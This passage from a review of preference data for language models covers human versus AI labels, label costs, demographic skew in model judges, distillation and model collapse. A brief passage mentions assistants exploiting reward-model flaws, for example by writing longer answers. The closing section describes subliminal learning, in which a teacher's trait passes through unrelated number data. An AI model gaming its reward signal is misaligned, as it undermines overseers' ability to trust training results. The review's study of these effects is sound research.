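The researchers compared this with ordinary DPO on all of the human labels. They measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the answer from before preference training. Across four datasets, the method averaged 68.8% against DPO's 66.4% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 70.6% against 65.1% for one with 7 billion. It did worse in one of the eight comparisons, scoring 69.9% against 71.9% on the full HH-RLHF dataset. In a test with only 20% of the human labels, it was still slightly ahead, at 70.3%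 against 69.7%.

This is surprising because the small models agreed with the human labels only 63 to 69% of the time. The weighting probably explains much of it. People would often disagree about the pairs that a small model labels with low confidence, and ordinary DPO gives those noisy labels full weight. But the evidence is limited because each result comes from a single training run. The researchers also first fine-tuned each model on the answers its own labeller had chosen, so the models appear to have had different starting points, and a weaker starting point is easier to beat.

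Afzali and colleagues also treat uncertain pairs in the opposite way from Xu and colleagues, who pay people to settle them. Either approach can be reasonable, depending on why the pair is uncertain. A human label is a waste of money if the two answers are about equally good. But if the small model is uncertain because it is weak in a subject such as chemistry, ignoring the pair means the larger model never learns from it.

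### Whose preferences get the human labels

All of these methods count a label as correct if it matches the human label, as if everyone would give the same one. That can hide a group whose preferences the AI labels get wrong. If an AI judge agrees with 90% of people 85% of the time, and with the other 10% only half the time, which is no better than chance, its average accuracy is still 81.5%.

Model judges seem to match some groups better than others. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 open-weight models with annotators who had rated how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. The models came closest to White and college-educated annotators, and matched men and women equally well. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), models judging what is legally reasonable answered more like older, White, male and more educated people.

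Averages can hide differences within human labels as well. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of an angry comment about abortion laws that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Both groups had the same average, but the men all chose one of two neighbouring ratings near the middle, while two of the women rated the comment not at all offensive and one rated it very offensive.

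When Occhipinti and colleagues told model judges to answer as members of particular groups, the models' ratings tended to move closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness. A developer who wants to represent a minority group may therefore have to ask its members instead of prompting a model to answer as one of them.

With a limited budget, that means deciding whom to ask. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a method for this. Each comparison in their data belongs to a particular person, and a model predicts that person's choice from a written profile. Buying a human label replaces the prediction with the real choice. The data's quality for person i is

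U_i = 1 − average squared error of the labels for person i

where a human label has an error of zero. Suppose two groups are the same size, the predictions have an expected squared error of 0.30 on every comparison from group A and 0.28 on every comparison from group B, and the budget covers half of all comparisons. A developer who wants the highest average quality will spend the entire budget on group A, because each label there removes slightly more error. Group B gets no human labels at all. Ding and colleagues prove that maximising the average can leave a group below its minimum standard even when the budget would have been enough to meet every group's standard.

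Their method instead ranks possible purchases by approximately

estimated error × priority of the person × (U_i + 0.5)^(ρ−1)

The developer can give a chosen group a higher priority and use ρ to favour people the data currently represents badly. The last factor disappears at ρ = 1, while at ρ = −5 someone with a U of 0.75 counts about 1.6 times as much as someone with a U of 0.85.

The researchers simulated this with invented people and preferences. With human labels for 20% of comparisons, extra priority for a chosen group and ρ = −5, the trained models achieved 75 to 86% of the improvement in predicting people's choices that true labels for every comparison would have given. The best competing method achieved 50 to 59%.

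Giving some people higher priority can lower the average quality of the data across everyone. When the researchers doubled the priority of a randomly chosen tenth of the people and left ρ at 1, that tenth received over a third of the human labels. The quality of its data rose by 9 to 10 points, but the average fell. With ρ = −5, the group gained about 4 points compared with equal treatment, and the average fell by no more than 0.2.

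### The labels needed before any are saved

A developer needs some human labels to learn where human labels help. HyPER's savings depend on MultiPref, in which people labelled every pair. If a developer had to build a similar dataset of 10,000 pairs for a new task, and then needed human labels for 37% of the project's own data, the method would save labels only on projects with more than about 16,000 pairs. Miranda and colleagues report that HyPER also works on datasets it wasn't trained on, so many developers could skip this step. Skipping it is less likely to work for an unusual task, such as evaluating legal advice in Portuguese, where the model judge may have different weaknesses.

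Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, reach a similar conclusion about a related statistical problem. A buyer can pay for the true answer to a question, or pay less to learn which of two AI guesses is closer to it. Their method needs an initial set of true answers to plan the spending. Without true answers, the final estimate can stay wrong no matter how many comparisons the buyer collects.

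Ding and colleagues avoid this requirement by having three other models predict each person's choice. If the first model gives an answer a 90% chance of being preferred and the other three give it 40% on average, the estimated error is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49, and the comparison is a good candidate for a human label. If the other three also average 90%, the estimated error is 0.09. But if all four models mispredict a group's choices in the same way, the estimated error will be low and the group will get few human labels. Since many models lean towards the preferences of the same kinds of people, this could happen to the groups whose labels are most needed.

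### From better labels to a better assistant

Most of the evidence for HyPER concerns reward models, which are only a means of training an assistant. The 7 to 13% gain on RewardBench shrank to 2 to 3% when the reward models were used to pick the best of several answers from a language model, and even that test doesn't involve training the language model.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) examined how well reward models' benchmark scores predict their usefulness. Across 113 reward models, scores on the new benchmark correlated at 0.87 with success at picking the best of 16 answers. The researchers then used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good assistants, provided they suited the model being trained. Reward models built from a different version of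 the base model often failed to help, even with high scores. So a better mix of labels may raise a decent reward model's score by several points without improving the assistant.

Reward models with similar scores can also produce very different assistants. *R-Align* (2026) used two judge models with comparable benchmark results to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but one assistant kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better assistant, and that it mattered more whether the assistant could exploit the reward model's flaws, for example by writing longer answers.

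Ding and colleagues found that differences in label quality can largely disappear in training. Changing which group had priority moved the quality of that group's labels by as much as 10 points. But in the two simulated populations where they trained models under four different settings, the results for people in the training data differed by at most 0.13 points, including for the chosen group. Choosing comparisons well did improve the trained models.

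Some studies find that targeted human labels improve the assistant itself. After DPO on HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues' model beat its starting point in 58.1% of comparisons judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against 55.7% with human labels throughout and 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels alone. Tests with human judges are rarer and smaller. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity to spread a few human labels across a dataset. Four people compared the resulting assistants with ones trained on the original 50,000 labels. The new assistants trained with DPO did worse, but one trained with IPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, did better. Ding and colleagues had 13 people rank answers by how well they suited a given person. The assistant with 20% human labels had almost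 the same average rank as the one with complete labels, 2.30 against 2.31, but it came first less often, 27% against 38%.

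## What the same money buys

Researchers first compared equal numbers of human and AI labels, regardless of cost. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 Large label pairs of answers that people had already labelled. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller model with reinforcement learning. People then judged the results.

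| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers. After correcting for length, the figures were 47% and 50%. The AI labels did this well even though the reward model trained on them was less accurate on summary pairs reserved for testing. It picked the summary people preferred 74% of the time, compared with 79% for the reward model trained on human labels.

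Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs $0.06, based on GPT-4's prices at the time, and that a human label costs $0.67, based on the per-word rates of a Google labelling service. At those prices, labelling all 92,000 pairs in the summary dataset would cost about $5,500 with a model and $62,000 with people.

Anyone who wants 92,000 labels should buy the AI ones, but the experiment doesn't show which kind a developer with $5,500 should buy. The same money would pay for about 8,200 human labels, and if those were enough to match the result from 92,000 AI labels, the two kinds would be equally good value.

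### An experiment with equal budgets

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) held the budget fixed instead of the number of labels. They trained three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts. For helpfulness, the main human-labelled source was the general part of HelpSteer3. For summaries, it was TL;DR, the dataset that Lee and colleagues had relabelled.

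Models produced all of the competing data. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 received a short description of a person and wrote a conversation between that person and a chatbot, ending with two candidate answers to the person's last message. For summaries, it invented a Reddit post and summarised it twice. Qwen3 32B then judged each pair 32 times, with the order shuffled, and the majority decided the label.

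The researchers priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30, a generated helpfulness pair at $0.0102 and a generated summary pair at $0.0194. They tested budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, and added a $13,000 budget for human data because the smaller budgets bought so little of it.

| Budget | Human-labelled pairs | Generated helpfulness pairs | Generated summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
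| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | – | – |

The researchers trained each model first on the chosen answers as demonstrations, then on the pairs with DPO. The win rate is the share of 2,048 test prompts on which gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, picked the trained model's answer over a reference answer. The researchers ran everything twice with different samples of data, and the sources ranked in the same order both times.

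Generated data produced most of its gains in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars. After that, Llama's and Qwen's win rates stayed level, and Olmo's fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. The human labels in HelpSteer3 barely changed any model's win rate at budgets up to $1,000. With $13,000 of these labels, Llama and Qwen exceeded their best results from generated data, but Olmo still fell short. The researchers tested no helpfulness budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so human labels may catch up at well under $13,000.

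Human labels never matched generated data on summaries. Llama reached a win rate of 72% with generated data and 59% with $13,000 of human-labelled data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well before training, with a win rate of 41%, but training on 230 human-labelled pairs lowered it to 20%. It took 6,000 pairs, or $7,800, to return to its starting level, and 12,000 pairs, or $15,600, to reach 53%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset disrupts a skill the model already has but is not large enough to improve it.

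Some of this gap comes from how much training each budget allowed. The researchers used batches of 16 and went through the data twice, so 76 pairs gave a model about ten updates in each stage, while 9,800 pairs gave it more than 1,200. A developer with only $100 for human labels probably wouldn't start from a base model. It would make more sense to fine-tune on free public demonstrations first, then pay people to compare the resulting model's answers. The experiment didn't test that approach, so its results for small human budgets are probably worse than those a careful buyer would get.

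HelpSteer3's prompts and answers are also unrelated to those the Tülu model wrote, so the better result at $100 could come from the text as much as from the labels. Lee and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only the labeller, but ignored the budget. Nobody seems to have kept both the text and the budget the same, by paying people to label a small sample of the generated pairs and comparing that with AI labels for as many pairs as the same money buys.

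### Preferences taken from Reddit

Training on one human source, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), left all three models worse than they were before training. SHP takes its labels from Reddit scores. A comment counts as the preferred answer if it has a higher score than an earlier comment on the same post. Banerjee and colleagues tried keeping only four question-and-answer forums, only pairs in which one score was more than twice the other, and only one pair per post. None of these filters closed the gap with HelpSteer3.

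A Reddit score reflects jokes, visibility and the habits of a forum as well as helpfulness. The comments are also poor examples of how a chatbot should answer, and the first stage of training teaches the model to write like them. Lee and colleagues had also tried SHP, and found no meaningful improvement with either the original labels or AI labels after correcting for length. If the scores were the only problem, the AI labels should have helped, so the comments are probably part of it.

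Training on Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless answers gave results between those of HelpSteer3 and SHP, even though the helpfulness test prompts came from the same collection. A dataset that closely matches the test is therefore not necessarily good to train on. Knowing how people made the judgements would help a buyer more than knowing only that people made them.

### Why the cheap labels level off

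Lambert's rule of thumb in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, that human labels are noisy and AI labels biased, can explain why one curve rises early and stops while the other rises late. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a single number, such as how strongly readers prefer short answers, by averaging n labels. Then

squared error = bias² + spread²/n

Bias is how far the average of unlimited labels would be from the truth, and spread is how much individual labels vary. Suppose, using invented figures, that human labels have a bias of 0.02, a spread of 0.5 and a price of $1.30 each, and that the judge model's labels have a bias of 0.10, a spread of 0.3 and a price of $0.01 each.

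| Budget | Human labels | Error | AI labels | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13 | 10 | 0.16 | 1,300 | 0.10 |
| $130 | 100 | 0.05 | 13,000 | 0.10 |
| $1,300 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 130,000 | 0.10 |

At $13, the judge's spread has almost averaged out, and the remaining error is nearly all bias, which another hundred thousand labels won't change. The error from human labels starts much higher but keeps falling as more are bought, and it drops below the judge's at about $34, which buys 26 labels.

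These dollar amounts don't apply to Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, because training a language model involves far more than estimating one number. But the general shape fits their helpfulness results. It also suggests that raising the ceiling would take a less biased judge or writer, rather than more pairs from the same two models. Banerjee and colleagues think their ceiling reflects the quality of the data, since one small model wrote every pair and one judge labelled them all.

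The formula predicts that extra AI labels are useless, but Olmo got worse with them. As its win rate fell, the share of its answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The share also rose for Llama's summaries, from 1.6% to 8.1%. Banerjee and colleagues recommend tracking this share during training because it costs almost nothing to measure and a sharp rise is a good reason to run a full test.

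People's bias may also be larger than the judge's, which is quite possible if the labels come from Reddit votes. If people's bias were 0.2 in the example above, human labels would be less accurate than the judge's at any budget.

### Splitting the budget

Buying some of each might combine the early gains from generated data with the higher maximum performance from human labels. Banerjee and colleagues tried this with $13,000. Generated pairs are so much cheaper that the mixture is hard to balance. With 90% of the money spent on human labels, the dataset still has about 14 generated helpfulness pairs for every human-labelled one, and even at 99% the generated pairs are slightly more numerous. The researchers therefore tested splits that put 95% to 99% of the money into human labels.

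The mixtures nearly always did worse than the better of the two sources alone, and sometimes worse than both. Llama's win rate on summaries was between 52% and 56% with a mixture, compared with 59% for human-labelled data and 72% for generated data. Lee and colleagues had also trained a reward model on human and AI labels together. The resulting summaries beat those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% with human labels alone, a difference small enough to be chance.

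Two differences may explain why this seems to contradict HyPER, in which Miranda and colleagues got better reward models from a mixture than from either source alone. First, HyPER selects which pairs people should label, whereas a split by dollars ignores what is in them. In the illustration, pooling equal numbers of human and AI labels gives a bias of 0.06, halfway between the biases of the two sources. Sending people the pairs that the judge gets wrong reduces the judge's bias directly. Second, HyPER chooses between a human and an AI label for the same pair, while Banerjee and colleagues combined two datasets with different prompts and styles of answer. A model trained on both may learn neither style well.

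Targeted labelling would also be much cheaper. Xu and colleagues matched full human labelling on TL;DR, the dataset that did poorly in the mixtures, with only 6 to 7% of the human labels. At Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness prices, judging 10,000 pairs with a model would cost about $100, and human labels for 600 of them would add $780. The total would be about $880, compared with $13,000 for human labels on all 10,000 pairs.

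However, these results are hard to compare because the experiments use different standards. Xu and colleagues count a label as correct if it matches the human one, so no other label can score higher than a human label. Banerjee and colleagues use a language model to judge quality.

Dong and colleagues study a related problem, in which cheap comparisons of AI guesses are worth adding to the true answers only if they provide enough information for their price. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small amount of targeted human data could raise the limit on what generated data can achieve.

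### What the prices include

Banerjee and colleagues estimated the price of the human data in this experiment, $1.30 a pair, from the labour bill of another project. In that project, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to provoke Anthropic's chatbots into giving harmful answers. The workers cost at least $60,000 for 38,961 conversations, or about $1.54 each. Dividing the $60,000 by the roughly 45,000 samples that Banerjee and colleagues count in the public release gives about $1.33.

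A conversation of this kind differs from a labelled pair because the workers wrote their own messages and, after each one, chose the more harmful of two replies. Most conversations had one to four turns, so a single conversation could produce several comparisons, and each comparison may have cost well under $1.30.

HelpSteer3, by contrast, has at least three judgements per pair, so even at $1 per judgement, 10,000 pairs would cost at least $30,000 rather than $13,000. Banerjee and colleagues checked that their conclusions hold for prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but that range covers neither possibility.

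Small purchases of human-labelled summaries would still give poor results at a lower price. If a pair cost only 33 cents, $1,000 would buy about 3,000 of them, and Qwen's win rate with 3,000 pairs was 31%, still below the untrained model's. A higher price would matter more on helpfulness, because human labels would need an even larger budget to catch up.

The budgets for both approaches also leave out engineers. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering and computing raised the cost of their dataset at least tenfold, which would be more than $15 per conversation. Generated data needs engineers to write the prompts and filter the output, and here the filters removed about half of what the Tülu model wrote. The budgets don't include training either, which takes over a hundred times as many updates on 98,000 pairs as on 769.

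The generated data could have been far cheaper. Of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness pairs, $1,053 went on judging and less than $16 on writing them, because the judge model produced 32 votes for every pair, each with an explanation. With one vote per pair, judging would have cost about $33 and the whole dataset about $48, or $0.0005 per pair instead of $0.0102. The cost of a summary pair would fall from $0.0194 to about $0.0007. The helpfulness data that cost $400 in the experiment would cost about $18.

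It isn't clear that the other 31 votes were worth buying. On average, 92% of the votes on a helpfulness pair and 88% of those on a summary pair agreed with the majority. Using one vote per pair instead of the majority would therefore change about one label in twelve for helpfulness and one in eight for summaries, presumably on the pairs with the closest votes.

Lee and colleagues found that extra votes could even reduce agreement with people. PaLM 2's labels for summaries matched human labels 78% of the time when it gave its most likely explanation, and 73 to 76% when they averaged its labels over 16 randomly sampled explanations. PaLM 2 is old and Qwen3 may behave differently, but agreement among a judge's votes is weak evidence that people would agree with it.

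A developer could keep two votes, one for each order of the answers, and spend the savings on a better model to write them. Even if that model cost twenty times as much per token as the Tülu model, the helpfulness dataset would cost about $377, roughly a third of the original price. That would be a better use of the money if the quality of the answers limits the results.

### Who decides the win rate

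Lee and colleagues had people judge their models, while Banerjee and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the judge. To check its judgments, two of the Banerjee researchers judged 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, the two agreed with each other 80% of the time, and with gpt-oss-20b 72% and 76% of the time, respectively. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, and with gpt-oss-20b 78% and 66% of the time.

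The researchers take this to mean that the model agrees with a person about as often as two people agree. That is a fair reading, but each figure comes from only 50 comparisons and has a margin of error of 11 to 14 percentage points. A second judge, Qwen3.8-27B, agreed with gpt-oss-20b on 84% of helpfulness comparisons and 66% of summary comparisons. The measure is therefore less reliable for summaries, the task on which human labels never caught up.

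A more specific reason to doubt the summary result is that the instructions for the judge that labelled the generated summaries closely resembled those for the judge that decided the win rate. Both judges were told to "place less weight on polished sentence fluidity for its own sake" and to focus on whether the important information was conveyed. The people who labelled TL;DR years earlier never saw these instructions. The model trained on the generated data therefore learned from labels based on nearly the same criteria used to test it, so some of its lead may reflect the instructions rather than better summaries.

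The final judge was also told to reject any summary longer than the original post. Models trained on TL;DR wrote summaries averaging 213 tokens, compared with 92 for models trained on generated data, so they probably lost more comparisons because of this rule. Readers may well want short summaries too, but the experiment can't show how much they would mind the longer ones.

On helpfulness, models trained on generated data won more often at small budgets than those trained on HelpSteer3, even though their answers were much shorter (82 tokens against 288). A bias towards long answers in the judge therefore doesn't explain their wins.

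Other evidence suggests that a judge model can at least tell which of two trained models is better. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, human and model judges favoured the same assistant in all six comparisons. The researchers used a model judge for the main results because human judges would have had to make about 20,000 comparisons.

Banerjee and colleagues would need far fewer comparisons to check their central claim. For each of the three models on each of the two tasks, people could compare the version trained on $13,000 of human-labelled data with the best version trained on generated data. At $1.30 per comparison, 500 comparisons for each of the six combinations would cost $3,900 in total.

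## What a student model takes over from its teacher

A student model can win comparisons because it has learned to solve problems as its teacher does or to imitate its teacher's style. Developers who reuse a teacher's outputs usually want its ability, but they may get mostly its style. Students can also learn things that nobody intended to teach them, including the teacher's name and its approach to harm.

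### Fluent imitators

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained base models to imitate ChatGPT. More than half of their data came from ShareGPT, the site that also supplied Vicuna's conversations, and the rest came from a research dataset and public Discord channels. The students ranged from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters to LLaMA with 13 billion. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

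On tests with right answers, the students did much worse. However much ChatGPT text they trained on, they scored no higher on knowledge and coding than their base models, and sometimes lower. Narrow training was more successful. The researchers took ten short factual questions from the Natural Questions benchmark, such as the name of the bird in *The Lion King*, and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones with answers. They then tested students on that benchmark.

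| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 targeted questions | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%, so the targeted questions closed more than half of the larger model's gap with it. But Natural Questions counts only exact matches, so some of the gain may have come from learning to answer in a few words, and some of the loss from learning to chat.

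Crowd workers probably missed the errors because the style was right. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% after training on the largest amount of ChatGPT text. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time, so the student had little room left to improve on this measure. In one example, ChatGPT and a student both explained how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the student's was completely wrong.

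Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. A larger base model helped more than extra imitation data. They also repeated other researchers' warning that demonstrations beyond a student's knowledge may teach it to guess, because it is trained to produce confident answers that it has no means of deriving.

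### Students that learn to reason

Student models have since learned much more than style, at least in mathematics, programming and science. This became possible when models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 began to output their full reasoning, so students could train on it as well as on the answers.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to make demonstrations from such reasoning. Their final dataset has 1.2 million examples, 850,000 of them in mathematics, with QwQ-32B as the teacher. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, without reinforcement learning, to produce OpenThinker3-7B. This model scored 53% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems that the team did not use when choosing its methods. Earlier models in the series, trained on smaller datasets with less refined methods, had scored 13%, 25% and 39%.

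This result fits fairly well with the 2023 one, though it looks like a reversal. OpenThoughts resembles the 6,000 targeted questions more than the ShareGPT mixture, because nearly all of it is practice for the kind of problem in the tests. It is also far larger, at around 10 billion tokens according to Lambert, while Gudibande and colleagues stopped at 150 million. The student model was also stronger to begin with, so training could build on more existing ability.

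Guha and colleagues also found that a model that is better at solving problems can be a worse teacher. DeepSeek-R1 beat QwQ-32B by 9 points on one programming benchmark and by 23 on a set of engineering entrance questions. But a student trained on QwQ-32B's solutions to a set of mathematics questions averaged 44.2 across eight benchmarks, while one trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the same questions averaged 41.6. A third teacher, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, produced a student that averaged 30.6.

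Checking the teacher's answers helped surprisingly little. When the team used a GPT model to remove mathematics solutions that seemed wrong, the student averaged 40.0, compared with 41.6 when the team removed the same number at random. The student may be learning how to work through a problem, and it can learn most of that from a solution with a mistake near the end. Or the filter may have removed hard questions along with the errors.

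### A start, or most of the result

Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation now mostly gives a model a start on a new skill. A developer entering a new field, such as research-level physics, collects prompts, gets answers from a leading model and fine-tunes on them. The developer then does a long stretch of further data work and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it did because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of the final performance. He also says that the strongest models are often awkward teachers, and that the best teacher may be an unexpected smaller model. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, mentions many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made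 the student worse.

Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, takes a similar but slightly stronger view. He describes distilled data as a useful way to get a model to solve some problems, so that reinforcement learning can then reward the successes. But he points out that DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. This was less efficient and the result was "slightly wonky", but it worked.

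OpenThinker3 is a reason for some caution about this. Guha and colleagues compared it with other models of 7 or 8 billion parameters trained on open data, including some trained with reinforcement learning. OpenThinker3 had the highest average score, using imitation alone. This suggests that distillation could supply most of a small model's performance in 2025. Lambert and Beren mainly discuss much larger models from leading companies, which rarely publish experiments that would separate the contributions of distillation and reinforcement learning.

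### Learning from the student's own answers

A student that trains only on a teacher's finished text gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, and its errors grow quickly with the length of the answer. If a student picks a wrong token once in a thousand, and every token after the first mistake is also wrong, an answer of 100 tokens will contain about 5 wrong tokens on average and an answer of 200 tokens about 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. If the student could recover immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Real models fall in between. The quadratic growth comes from a theorem about robots and other agents that imitate an expert, and Lambert treats it as an analogy for language models.

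On-policy distillation limits this damage, because the teacher scores the student's own answers. To compare its objective with that of training on fixed text, we need a measure of how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) × log[P(token) / Q(token)]

The two objectives, as Lambert gives them, are then

offline loss = average over the teacher's answers of Σ KL(teacher ‖ student)

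on-policy loss = average over the student's answers of Σ KL(student ‖ teacher)

where each sum runs over the positions in an answer. A developer who has only the teacher's text can't calculate the first loss exactly, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning on enough of that text pushes the student in the same direction. The per-token score for on-policy distillation in the section on cheaper models is a sampled version of the second loss with the sign reversed.

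The formulas differ in whose answers they use and also in the order of the two models inside the KL. The order matters when a student is too small to copy its teacher perfectly. Here is an invented case with three possible next tokens and two imperfect students:

| | Teacher | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Token B | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Token C | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
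| KL(teacher ‖ student) | | 0.35 | 1.57 |
| KL(student ‖ teacher) | | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The offline order favours student 1, which covers both of the teacher's choices but puts a third of its probability on token C, which the teacher almost never uses. The on-policy order favours student 2, which rarely produces token B but also rarely produces anything the teacher wouldn't. Student 2 is the better one to deploy if C is a false statement. But if A and B are two good ways to begin a story, student 2 will be duller because it will nearly always begin with A.

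*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) tested these choices separately. The teacher was a version of Google's T5 with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. Distillation on the students' own answers produced 2.1 times the improvement of the usual methods on summaries, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. The basic version of the method keeps the offline order of the KL and changes only the source of the training text, so using the student's own text is clearly part of the benefit. The best order depended on the task. Moving towards KL(student ‖ teacher) made the students' answers less varied, as the invented case would suggest.

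The student needs to be reasonably good before the teacher starts correcting its output, because it learns little from corrections to nonsense. Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned their student first. In practice, a developer would often train the student on fixed text first and then on the teacher's feedback.

### The teacher's name and tastes

Some student models call themselves by their teacher's name. According to Lambert, some Chinese models say they are Claude because they were trained on Claude's text. Next-token training teaches a model which words often occur together, so a student trained on enough of Claude's text also learns how Claude introduces itself. Developers can delete most of these introductions from the data before training, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3.

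A teacher's stylistic preferences are harder to search for. If a judge model prefers answers that read like its own, its labels will reward that style, and the student will move towards it without training on any text the judge wrote. The size of this preference varies a lot between judges. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers to the Arena-Hard questions with other judges' ratings of the same answers. The differences ranged from −38%, where a judge rated its own answers lower than the other judges did, to +90%.

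Many published figures for self-preference are also too high or too low, since a strong model may rate its own answers above a rival's because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's score for its own answer with a trusted score for the same answer. If the judge gives its answer 9 and the trusted score is 8, the bias is one point. If the trusted score is also 9, there is no bias, even if the rival's answer is much worse.

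*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judge models also favour students trained on their outputs, especially small students, and that this bias is harder to detect on subjective questions. A developer who uses GPT-4o both to write the training data and to judge the student will therefore tend to overrate the student. A judge from another model family would be better, although it may have trained on some of the same text.

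Students presumably take over cultural leanings in much the same way. Gudibande and colleagues list a teacher's biases among what an imitator inherits, and Jinnai and Honda cite research in which ChatGPT's answers matched American culture most closely. There seem to be no direct measurements of how much of this leaning reaches a student, and the closest available figures are for stereotypes. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from reasoning teachers gave stereotyped answers to 10.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The students could have learned the teachers' stereotypes, or training on reasoning could have weakened restraint they already had.

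### Reusing outputs again and again

A student model can become the teacher of the next model. If this continues, it may lead to model collapse, in which each model under-represents rare facts and styles, the next model learns from that narrower text, and small mistakes accumulate.

A toy calculation shows how models trained on other models' output can lose a rare style, and how adding human writing, the usual remedy, limits the loss. Assume each model reproduces the style at only 90% of the rate in its training data. If every model trains entirely on the previous one's output, the tenth model will use the style at 35% of the rate in human writing, and the style will eventually disappear. If half of each model's training data is human writing, the decline stops at about 82% of the human rate. If only a tenth is human writing, it stops at about 47%.

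So fresh human data prevents total loss, though in this example some loss remains. Lambert reads the research similarly. He associates collapse mainly with models that train on their own unfiltered, repetitive output, and says that mixing in human data, using several different teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality largely prevent it. Leading developers use model-written data on a huge scale without the catastrophic decline that the strongest versions of the theory predicted.

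Most alignment datasets also involve only one or two rounds of reuse, so long-run collapse is less of a worry than the narrowing that happens in a single round. The remedy also depends on the human data coming from people, and some paid annotators use chatbots.

### Traits in unrelated data

Filtering can't remove everything a teacher passes on. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait.

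Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal and thought about that animal all the time. Then they asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about the animal, and asked this copy questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

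Before training, the Qwen model they used mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After it trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the figure reached 50.4%. But this was the best case with Qwen's standard instructions, and it depended on how they trained the student. They used LoRA, a cheap method that freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complex the correction can be. At rank 2, the student mentioned wolves 1% of the time. That share peaked at rank 32 and fell to 10.3% at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, subliminal learning disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they removed the standard opening instruction ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud...") before asking about animals.

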